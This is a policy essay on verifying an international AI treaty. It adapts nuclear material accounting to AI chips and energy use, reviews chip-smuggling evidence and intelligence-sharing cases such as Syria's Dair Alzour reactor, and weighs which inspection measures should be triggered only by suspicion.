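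### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear plants take stock at intervals, and inspectors check whether the books balance. In the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the gap is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the closing stock. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms. If it measures 107, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

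Inspectors compare the gap with the standard error of the account, which combines the measurement uncertainties in all four terms. Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap of 3 kilograms if the standard error is 1 kilogram, but could easily explain it if the standard error is 5. Inspectors also compare the gap with the significant quantity, roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

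Accounting works badly when the standard error exceeds the significant quantity. A plant that processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with an overall error of 1% would have a standard error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there would have to rely heavily on other measures, such as seals and cameras.

The glossary treats countable items differently from loose material. Inspectors expect some gap with powders and liquids, which stick to pipes and are hard to measure exactly. With items such as fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, and any other result points to a problem, even if it is only a clerical mistake. AI chips are items, which makes them easier to account for than loose material.

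Accounts of declared material cannot rule out a secret stock, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. A chip account could partly avoid this weakness by starting at the factory, since only a few companies make advanced chips.

### An account for chips

No treaty requires anyone to keep such an account, so the figures here are invented. They cover one country over one quarter.

| Line in the account | Chips | Where the number comes from |
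| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 100,000 | Previous physical count |
| Received | + 18,000 | Makers' sales, customs and installation records |
| Sold or moved abroad | − 1,500 | Contracts and export papers |
| Failed or scrapped | − 1,500 | Warranty returns and recyclers' receipts |
| Expected stock | 115,000 | |
| Closing stock | 113,800 | New physical count |
| Unaccounted for | 1,200 | |

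Chip counts can contain errors even though chips are discrete items. Chips sit inside servers, and inspectors who can't open every server may count racks and check a sample. Customs forms may list servers or dollar values instead of chips, and a technician may throw away a dead chip without recording it. If the opening count, receipts, removals and closing count each have an independent standard error of 150 chips, the combined standard error is the square root of 4 × 150², or 300 chips.

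The gap is therefore four standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 accounts. But a bell curve describes the sum of many small mistakes, so the calculation is much weaker evidence against a single large mistake, such as a lost invoice for 1,200 chips, which would produce the same gap.

Serial numbers would help with both. If makers registered every chip, inspectors would have a list of 1,200 particular chips and could ask what happened to each one. Inspectors would still need to return unannounced, because companies can remove chips from servers after an inspection, as they did in American smuggling cases described by Tom's Hardware.

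A state that cheated carefully would also stay below the alarm level. If the secretariat reacted only to gaps above 900 chips, or three standard errors, the state could take 600 every quarter and have 4,800 after two years. The IAEA guards against this by adding up the gaps over several periods. One quarter's closing count is the next quarter's opening count, so most of the counting errors cancel in the running total. After eight quarters, the total's standard error would be only about 640 chips, so a gap of 4,800 would be easy to detect.

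Baker (2023) estimated in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspections to verify AI chips would be no more costly or disruptive than the nuclear inspections states already accept. His estimate was rough, and the stock of chips has grown enormously since.

### What the missing chips could compute

A chip account also needs something like a significant quantity. The treaty would presumably set a limit in FLOP, so inspectors have to convert chips into computation:

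computation = chips × speed × utilization × time

Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that the training run achieves 40% of that speed. In 90 days, 1,200 such chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Allowing for two standard errors in the chip count gives a range of roughly 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

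Whether that matters depends on the threshold, which no government has yet agreed to.

| Assumed threshold | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Time that 1,200 chips would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 24 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 8 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 6.6 years |

The example account works well with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because its standard error of 300 chips is less than a tenth of the number a violator would need for a 90-day run. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the error would be almost as large as the number of chips used in the violation, so inspectors would need serial numbers or better counts.

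The computing power of missing chips depends on their model as well as their number. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, has a database of suspected smuggling. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 50,000 missing chips, most of them Nvidia's newer B200s, with about 111,000 H100s. If the 1,200 missing chips were of the same mix, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, twice the first estimate.

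These figures are upper limits of a sort, because they assume that the chips work together in one cluster. Chips scattered among dozens of black-market buyers could not easily carry out a single large run. However, a violator could add chips from its declared stock, and no chip count would reveal that.

### Energy accounts

A developer could leave all its chips in place and use some of them for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates searching for hidden data centers from accounting for how known ones are used. One of its proposals for the second task relies on sensors such as power meters. Trusted computers would rerun parts of the declared work to check that the developer described it honestly, and inspectors would check whether all the declared work added up to the total implied by the meter readings.

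Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts on average over 90 days. The power figures below are again assumptions.

| | Average power (MW) | Standard error (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metered total | 100 | 0.5 |
| Declared workloads | 66 | 3.3 |
| Idle chips and standby equipment | 6 | 1.2 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 18 | 1.8 |
| Unexplained residual | 10 | 4.0 |

If a working chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, and cooling and power conversion add a quarter, each chip uses 1.25 kilowatts at the meter. The 10-megawatt residual could then power 8,000 chips, which would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, well over a threshold of 10²⁵. But the uncertainty is large. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 2 to 18 megawatts, enough to power between roughly 1,600 and more than 14,000 chips.

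Ordinary mistakes could explain much of the residual. Suppose the idle equipment actually drew 9 megawatts because the operator kept its chips ready to start immediately. Suppose also that hot weather raised cooling and conversion losses from 25% of the computing load to 30%. Those two corrections would account for 7.5 of the 10 megawatts.

New hardware makes the problem worse. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use as an unsolved research problem, and it should be hardest for chips that nobody outside the company has tested. If the error on declared workloads rose from 5% to 10%, the standard error of the residual would rise to 7 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt gap would be unremarkable. Newer chips also tend to do more arithmetic for the same energy, so each unexplained megawatt could power a larger hidden run. Collecting data for longer would not help much, because an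 error in a chip's assumed power use does not average out over time.

In this example, the energy account is about ten times less precise than the chip account. Its standard error of 4 megawatts corresponds to 3,200 chips, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days. Its advantages are that it can expose the misuse of declared chips and trace a gap to a particular building.

### How well anyone can track chips today

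The best evidence comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and investigators have been trying to determine how many reached the country anyway.

The clearest example of a gap in chip accounts is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips was more than a third of the imports. In a single cluster, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a month.

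Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia said in December 2025 it had checked additional warehouses holding the missing equipment, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware. Stanciuc also reports that Malaysian trade records list 17,544 newer Nvidia chips arriving for Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company.

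The warehouse explanation is plausible in principle. A letter from Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. But TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reports that, according to filings, restricted Nvidia servers are at a site tied to Megaspeed's founder. This does not establish that the servers came from the missing stock.

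American investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. The investigation was still open eighteen months later. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections, and in November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. A census that recorded serial numbers could have answered many of these questions in 2025.

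Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are much less certain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, but said it could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

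Epoch AI reached that figure in two ways. One started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each probably sold. The median results were close, at about 530,000 and 700,000. But the first method assumes that outsiders detect about a quarter of diverted chips, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's own range for that share is 10% to 80%.

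Customs data offer another check, similar to the IAEA's comparison of what a shipper says it sent with what the receiver measured. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could ordinary differences in record-keeping, if Malaysia recorded servers as exports to Hong Kong and China recorded the same servers as imports from Malaysia.

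Searching individual trade records finds far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and said its findings almost certainly understated the problem.

Outsiders can sometimes find very large data centers and estimate their capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Outsiders have less success with smaller or more secretive sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Under the assumptions above, a hidden site with the 3,200 chips needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would draw only about 4 megawatts.

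Public data can show that large numbers of chips are missing, but they are far too coarse to detect a 1% shortfall in one country. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales of one chip model in early 2022 ranges from about 113,000 to 191,000 units. A treaty secretariat would need chipmakers' sales records, followed by physical counts, to detect a 1% shortfall.

### Innocent explanations and cheap questions

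A large gap can come from a harmless difference in record-keeping. In early 2025, Nvidia was billing more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while a Singaporean official said chips shipped there made up less than 1% of its revenue (Fortune, 2025). An inspector who counted chips by billing address would have concluded that most of Singapore's chips were missing.

Companies usually sell finished chips weeks or months after making the main parts, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out, and export controls can leave them with chips they cannot sell. An account that starts from factory output has to allow for both. Even specialists make simple errors in these estimates, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction of a subtraction error that had inflated its estimate of the world's stock by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

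Most of these explanations are cheap to test, and none of the questions below requires access to code or weights.

| Innocent explanation | Question to ask | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The billing address is in another country | Where did the carrier deliver the chips? | Delivery papers name the inspected state |
| The chips are in transit or in storage | Which warehouse, and which serial numbers? | A spot check fails to find them |
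| The chips failed | Who received the dead ones? | Neither the maker nor a recycler has a record |
| Someone made a bookkeeping error | Do the original invoices give the same total? | The gap remains after a recount |
| Hot weather raised cooling power | Did the residual follow the outdoor temperature? | It was just as large on cold nights |
| New chips use more power than expected | How much power does a standard test job draw? | The job draws what the model predicted |

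An explanation for a gap is useful if it contains details that someone else can check. For example, an operator's statement that the missing chips are in a warehouse is not useful until it includes an address and a count. A state that gives false details also takes some risk, because a spot check at the address would produce evidence of deception, which is more serious than an accounting gap.

### When to ask and when to visit

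The secretariat should be able to ask about small gaps routinely. If chipmakers register serial numbers, any missing chip could justify a query. Otherwise, a gap of two standard errors would be a reasonable threshold. If 200 data centers each reported four times a year, honest operators would receive about 18 unnecessary queries annually at that threshold, which is tolerable if a query is private and takes a day to answer. Three standard errors would be a better minimum for a visit, because honest operators would exceed it only about once a year.

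A visit should also depend on the gap being large enough to matter and on the operator failing to explain it. The 1,200 missing chips easily pass the statistical test, but they would need eight months to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a forbidden run, so the secretariat has time to ask for serial numbers and delivery papers first. If the operator cannot produce them within a couple of weeks, inspectors should visit and recount the chips.

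The 10-megawatt residual is a harder case, because the possible violation is larger and the evidence is weaker. At 2.5 standard errors, it justifies a query and a test job. If neither explains the residual, inspectors could visit to check the meters and count the racks, which would reveal much less than reading the developer's code.

For the largest gaps, asking for an explanation before inspecting may take too long. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon component, which takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. An AI agreement could similarly base its deadlines on how long the missing chips would need to reach the threshold. With a gap the size of Megaspeed's, the missing chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days, so a ten-day period for answering questions, like the one in the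 chemical treaty, would last longer than the violation. In such a case, the query and the visit should start at the same time.

Inspectors also need a location to inspect. If the gap is in the energy account, they can go to the building with the unexplained load, but a gap in the chip account shows only where the missing chips should have been. Inspectors can recount the chips at those sites and check any warehouse the operator names. If the chips have gone to an undeclared data center, someone will have to find it by other means.

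## National intelligence as grounds for inspection

Intelligence agencies are often the first outsiders to find an undeclared site, because they can intercept messages and recruit informants in places where inspectors have no right to go. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, Hans Blix says that inspectors cannot go "like heroin dogs sniffing through every kilometer of a country" and need to know which building or city to search. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that agencies and inspectors complement each other because agencies are better at finding the first evidence, while inspectors can enter the site and have the legitimacy to confirm or disprove the allegation.

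But passing on a tip can expose its source. Suppose an agency has an informant who photographed the inside of a secret reactor. If its government makes an accusation but withholds the photographs, other governments have little reason to believe it. If it releases them, the accused state can work out who took them and learns what to remove first. If the government says nothing, the informant stays safe but the work on the reactor continues. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods.

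### Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria secretly built a reactor at Dair Alzour, in its eastern desert. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American intelligence agencies found it. Information collected since 2001 pointed to nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea, but the agencies did not know where the work was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a project in the Dair Alzour region, searched satellite images, and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide the building's shape, and analysts could not tell from above what it was for.

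In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building. Analysts confirmed the location by matching the windows, doors and ducts to satellite images. The interior shots showed a reactor vessel much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium.

The agencies were certain it was a reactor but had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had not found the program's other parts. President George W. Bush later wrote that he could not justify an attack without confirmation of a weapons program and had urged Israel to try diplomacy, according to The National's *IAEA considers forced inspection of Syrian nuclear site*. The lack of confirmation would have mattered less to the IAEA, since Syria had to declare a reactor whatever its purpose.

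Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007. Syria removed equipment, often at night or under tarpaulins. It blew up the remains on October 10 and had buried them by the end of the month. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, according to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. That was about a year after it obtained the photographs and seven months after the strike.

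At the briefing, officials refused to discuss their sources, but they said they had stayed silent for so long because they feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel and start a wider war. Dair Alzour is therefore not a pure case of a government protecting its sources, though the delay did the same damage to the evidence.

Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), their samples contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the building had been a missile facility and the uranium came from Israeli bombs. The IAEA considered that source of the uranium improbable, given the shape and spread of the particles. The agency asked to return to the site, examine the debris and visit three other locations possibly connected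 to the reactor. Syria refused, saying the sites were military and not nuclear. The agency replied, as it had to North Korea, that military sites were not exempt, and repeatedly offered arrangements to protect sensitive information.

### Why the IAEA did not request a special inspection

*The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) argued that the agency was letting Syria end the investigation by saying no. A special inspection would have turned a voluntary request into a legal demand, and a refusal would have given the Board grounds to find Syria in non-compliance. The paper also objected to the then Director General's remark that countries, like people, are innocent until proven guilty. Its reason was that a state, unlike a suspect in a police investigation, can prevent inspectors from proving its guilt by keeping them out.

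They also suggested that the Board could report the case to the Security Council for information only, and that Council members could promise not to impose sanctions if Syria cooperated fully, even if the building proved to have been a reactor.

The United States also pressed for a special inspection. VOA reported that Yukiya Amano, by then Director General, told reporters it was "one of the options" but that he would keep asking for voluntary access. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in September 2011, Chaim Braun of Stanford University gave two reasons for the secretariat's choice to seek voluntary access. Special inspections would lose value as a tool if inspectors found little, and finding proof could cause political trouble within Syria, in its relations with other treaty members and in its early peace talks with Israel.

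Together, these reasons would rule out almost any special inspection, because every inspection either finds something important or doesn't. The worry about finding little was reasonable for Dair Alzour, which Syria had cleared, but less so for the three other locations, which Israel had not bombed.

The IAEA checked the American claims against other evidence. Commercial satellite images showed a building about the same size as the Yongbyon reactor. Two governments supplied pictures of the ruin taken before it was demolished, and a radar image that the IAEA bought was consistent with those pictures, within the limits of its resolution. The pumps on the river could cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said they served a water treatment plant, but it connected them to the plant only after the strike.

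On May 24, 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. According to Hibbs (2011), *The IAEA and Syria*, its experts were virtually certain, and cautious lawyers added the qualification. On June 9 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and could veto any action by the Council.

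Diplomats from the abstaining countries told Crail that "very likely" was not definitive, and they were uneasy about the agency's reliance on other governments' intelligence. Heinonen, who led the investigation until August 2010, thought the case would have been clearer if the secretariat had used all its powers. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, said the referral would have had "much more substance" if Syria had refused a special inspection.

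Pellaud's argument is persuasive because the agency would have witnessed the refusal firsthand, and nobody would have had to trust an American photograph. That evidence would not have won over every opponent, though. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed was not a threat.

### The fuel that turned up in 2026

Syria's new government gave inspectors the access that Assad had refused. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about an undeclared site near Damascus and invited inspectors in. The site was apparently "Site 99", which the United States and Israel had been watching for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). The visit followed American diplomacy with Syria and Israel.

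*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Al-Monitor (2026) adds that 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods. When reporters asked in 2008 where the Syrian reactor's fuel would come from, American officials had nothing to share.

The tip about the site gave the right location but was apparently wrong about what was there. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that a week before the visit became public, American officials were describing the material as yellowcake, a refined ore. Finished fuel rods are much closer to use in a reactor than yellowcake is.

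The agency has now concluded that Assad's government failed to report the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). On September 9 the Board unanimously ended the investigation. Britain's representative said she still wanted to know where the material had come from (Farrey, *Syria*, 2026).

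### How spying damaged the UN inspectors in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors kept away from intelligence agencies. Leslie Thorne, a British inspector, told the Los Angeles Times that his neck "would have been wrung" if he had hinted at such contact. After the war, the CIA passed inspectors information from an Iraqi defector that helped them find the nuclear work routine visits had missed.

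Similar ties later hurt the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked alongside the IAEA to eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the commission's monitoring equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the reported operation had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it.

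The Arms Control Association recounts that Iraq, which already resented the inspections, used the spying allegations as an excuse to stop dealing with UNSCOM, and that the UN replaced UNSCOM later that year. Saddam's government would have wanted the inspectors out anyway, but the allegations gave it a credible complaint. They also matched the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections will help an enemy in a war.

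UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, tightly controlled the intelligence that governments gave it, according to the Washington Institute. An inspectorate could go further and promise never to give governments any information in return. That would reassure the inspected state, but intelligence agencies would not learn whether their tips had been right and might share less.

### Documents that Iran could not examine

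Other governments gave the IAEA documents suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear warhead. The agency could not show Iran all of them, and Iran dismissed them as forgeries.

An honest government can't easily disprove a document it hasn't seen, because it can't check the date, the signature or whether the named office ever existed. A guilty government can also complain that it hasn't seen the document to avoid answering questions, and if it does get the full file, it may discover who leaked it. By June 2011 Iran had refused to discuss the allegations for three years, according to Hibbs. Outsiders could not tell from the refusal alone whether Iran was guilty.

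Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by asking about facts that Iran could check without the documents, such as what a named workshop made. If the answers are false, the inspectors have evidence of their own. This depends on access to the workshop and its staff, which a state can also refuse.

### Ways to use a tip without exposing its source

A government could share its evidence only with the treaty's secretariat. Carnegie and Carson argue that an organization equipped to keep secrets can analyze intelligence and act on it without exposing how a government got it. However, other governments then have to trust the secretariat, and Hibbs found that many non-aligned countries did not accept the IAEA secretariat's technical judgment on Syria. Hibbs (2012) adds in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade changing the IAEA's safeguards system without explaining the changes to member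 states.

Secrecy also addresses only one of the reasons states withhold intelligence about violations. The United States said it had kept quiet about Dair Alzour to prevent a war. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a treaty by showing how common they are.

Independent corroboration lets other governments check a claim without seeing the original evidence. Commercial satellite images corroborated the claims about Dair Alzour's size and water supply fairly well, but the IAEA took three years to reach a conclusion. The images could not have replaced the interior photographs, since even American analysts had not recognized the reactor from above.

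Another option is to give inspectors only a location. They may then not know what to look for, and they can't judge how reliable the tip is. David Kay, who led an inspection team in Iraq, warned that a country like North Korea could plant false tips so that inspectors found nothing. He thought it would be hard to justify a fourth visit after three had failed. Even a location can reveal the source of a tip. A secretariat could hide which tip was real by visiting several places at once, but only if it already had the right to enter them.

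The parties could also appoint a small panel of security-cleared experts to read the intelligence and report only whether it justified an inspection. The United States did something similar when it briefed 22 senior members of Congress on the Syrian reactor in September and October 2007, months before the public learned of its evidence. Those members all belonged to the government that held the secret, whereas in a treaty between rivals, the accused state would want its own expert on the panel, and the accuser would not want to show that expert an informant's photographs. Both sides might accept experts from neutral countries, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

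Whistleblowers can report directly to the secretariat instead of a national agency, so that no government has to make the accusation. Wasil and colleagues propose anonymous channels, legal protection and payment for information that proves correct. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to. The bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customer funds, and the commission later awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed it.

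Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with employees, because a violator might block other ways of contacting inspectors. Interviewing every employee would also help hide who reported a violation.

Legal protection for whistleblowers works well when a company breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. If the government runs the secret project, the courts that should protect whistleblowers may try them for espionage. A treaty could offer asylum abroad, but a whistleblower's family might still be at risk. Large rewards would also attract false reports, so the secretariat would need enough staff to check them and should ask for details it can test.

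### Tips about data centers and training runs

Wasil and colleagues describe several sources that could reveal a violation of an AI agreement, and ways to evade them. Most of these sources would reveal much more about a building than about the work inside it.

| Source | Undeclared data center | Forbidden training run | How a violator could hide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | At most, signs that the site is busy | Build underground or release heat into a large body of water |
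| Intercepted messages | Instructions to builders and suppliers | Discussion of the run's size or purpose | Use strong encryption or meet in person |
| Insiders | The address, the owner and the number of chips | Code, logs and the run's purpose | Keep the team small and isolated |
| Procurement records | Purchases of chips and cooling equipment | Little, because the same chips could do permitted work | Use shell companies, older chips or local suppliers |

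Suppose an electrician reports that a warehouse contains 10,000 undeclared chips. Archived satellite images may show when large cooling units appeared on the roof, and chip and power records may support the report. If the electrician supplies a photograph of the interior, analysts can compare the doors and windows in it with those in exterior images, as the Americans did at Dair Alzour. Builders, drivers or neighbors could also have reported the warehouse, so naming it would not clearly identify the electrician as the source. Inspectors who arrive a week later may find the chips gone, but the owner could not easily remove the power supply and cooling system built for them.

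An engineer might report that a laboratory used a declared data center for a training run five times the permitted size and labeled it as ordinary customer work. Overhead images could not corroborate the report, because the building would look the same either way. The engineer's proof might be a screenshot or a copied log, both of which are easy to forge. Perhaps a dozen people knew how the run was set up, and the laboratory's access records may show which of them opened the log, so the laboratory might be able to identify the engineer.

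The laboratory could delete its own copy in minutes. If inspectors did obtain the finished weights, they could prove that the model existed but could not reliably tell how much computation went into it.

A tip about software is therefore most useful if the operator already had to keep records that nobody can alter without detection, like those in Daley's proposed treaty. The engineer could tell the secretariat which week and which group of chips to check. The secretariat could then find the violation in those records and leave the engineer out of its report.

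False tips would also do more harm in AI inspections than in chemical ones. The owner of an empty warehouse loses little if inspectors search it, but inspectors who read an innocent laboratory's code may see valuable secrets. Competitors therefore have a motive to plant false tips.

Governments would have to act on good tips much faster than the United States did in the Syrian case. The United States briefed the IAEA a year after obtaining the photographs, and in that time a developer could complete four 90-day training runs.

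A treaty's wording could reduce how much intelligence a government has to reveal to justify an inspection. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that protected national technical means from interference and seven that banned concealment, all of them in treaties between two countries. If an AI agreement banned hiding data centers from satellites, a government could point to a false roof in a commercial image without revealing what it knew about the chips underneath. Intent would be hard to prove, because companies also screen their buildings for ordinary security reasons.

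Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This could work well at declared data centers that already have monitoring equipment. It would be less useful for finding hidden sites, where the first evidence would probably still come from an intelligence agency or an insider.

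## Which AI measures to reserve for cases of suspicion

A tip from an engineer or an unexplained gap in chip records is useful only if the agreement lets inspectors act on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and three include re-running declared workloads. But a proposal can include both routine and suspicion-triggered inspections without specifying which records or systems inspectors may examine in each.

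Even the most detailed draft does not list what inspectors could examine during a challenge inspection. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. Under its terms, a party with credible information could seek a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours.

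### Three tests

A measure belongs in the suspicion-triggered tier if it exposes a lot of secret information, no less revealing check answers the same question, and it still works when inspectors use it only after suspicion arises.

Exposure depends on what a rival could do with the information and for how long. A chip count goes out of date when the owner buys more chips, but an inspector who learns a training method will still know it after the inspection ends. Sometimes a less revealing check is enough. Inspectors can find out whether a warehouse holds 10,000 chips by counting them, so they have no reason to read the owner's code.

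It is easy to overlook that some measures fail if they start only after suspicion arises. Chips that were in a building last month are probably still there, but an operator that kept no logs last month can't produce honest ones now. Often the solution is to split the measure, so that the operator keeps records continuously and inspectors read them only when they have grounds for suspicion.

The results also depend on what the agreement bans. The discussion below assumes that it limits undeclared training runs, as Daley's proposed treaty does. An agreement that banned dangerous abilities or certain training data would rely more on testing models and less on counting chips.

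### Chip counts, site visits and summary reports

On a site visit, inspectors count racks and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the declared list. In the earlier example of a country that should have had 115,000 chips but was missing 1,200, a sample of 300 would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors learn the data center's size, layout and equipment, but not what anyone computes there.

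Inspectors have to do more than read labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run and that nobody has tampered with the stickers.

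They would reserve physical visits for high-risk exports and cases where something looks wrong. For continuous monitoring, they prefer to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers. Their reason is mainly cost, since the American export control agency has a small budget and many chips to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspections as ready to use but labor-intensive. A treaty secretariat responsible for a few hundred large data centers could probably afford routine visits, and these would reveal too little sensitive information to justify reserving them for cases of suspicion.

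Entry to an undeclared site has to depend on suspicion, even if the inspectors only want to count chips. The site is not on any list of places to inspect, and the building may hold unrelated secrets, as in a chemical inspection.

Summary usage reports also fit the routine tier, because an operator that reported only after someone raised a suspicion could choose figures to fit the evidence. Each quarter, the operator would state how many chip-hours went to training, to running finished models and to other work, along with the size of its largest training run. The operator's own report isn't proof by itself, but inspectors can compare its totals with the chip and power accounts. The report does reveal how much computing power the operator has and how heavily that power is used.

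### Detailed logs

A detailed log records which chips ran each job, when, and for which customer. Suppose an operator reports 40 customer jobs that used 200 chips each. The quarterly totals would be the same if these jobs were actually one large training run. But if the log shows that all 8,000 chips started together, exchanged data constantly for 90 days and stopped together, the jobs were probably a single run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

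The log would also give a rival the names of customers, the timing of experiments and a good idea of which projects the laboratory considers important. Inspectors should therefore read it only on suspicion, and only for the chips and weeks in question.

Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to evade a data center inspection. The operator could file a cryptographic commitment to the log with the secretariat every day. This is a short code computed from the log that reveals nothing useful about its contents but lets inspectors detect any later change. It doesn't prove that the log was accurate when the operator wrote it, so inspectors also need a way to check the log against the computation itself.

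### Re-running part of a declared workload

Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one such test in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. During a training run, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, together with the data, the settings and the starting point for any random choices. An inspector later picks one interval, loads the weights from its beginning, repeats the computation and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. If the developer invented the record, the two should not match.

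Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If 5% of the intervals were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false interval, however long the run was.

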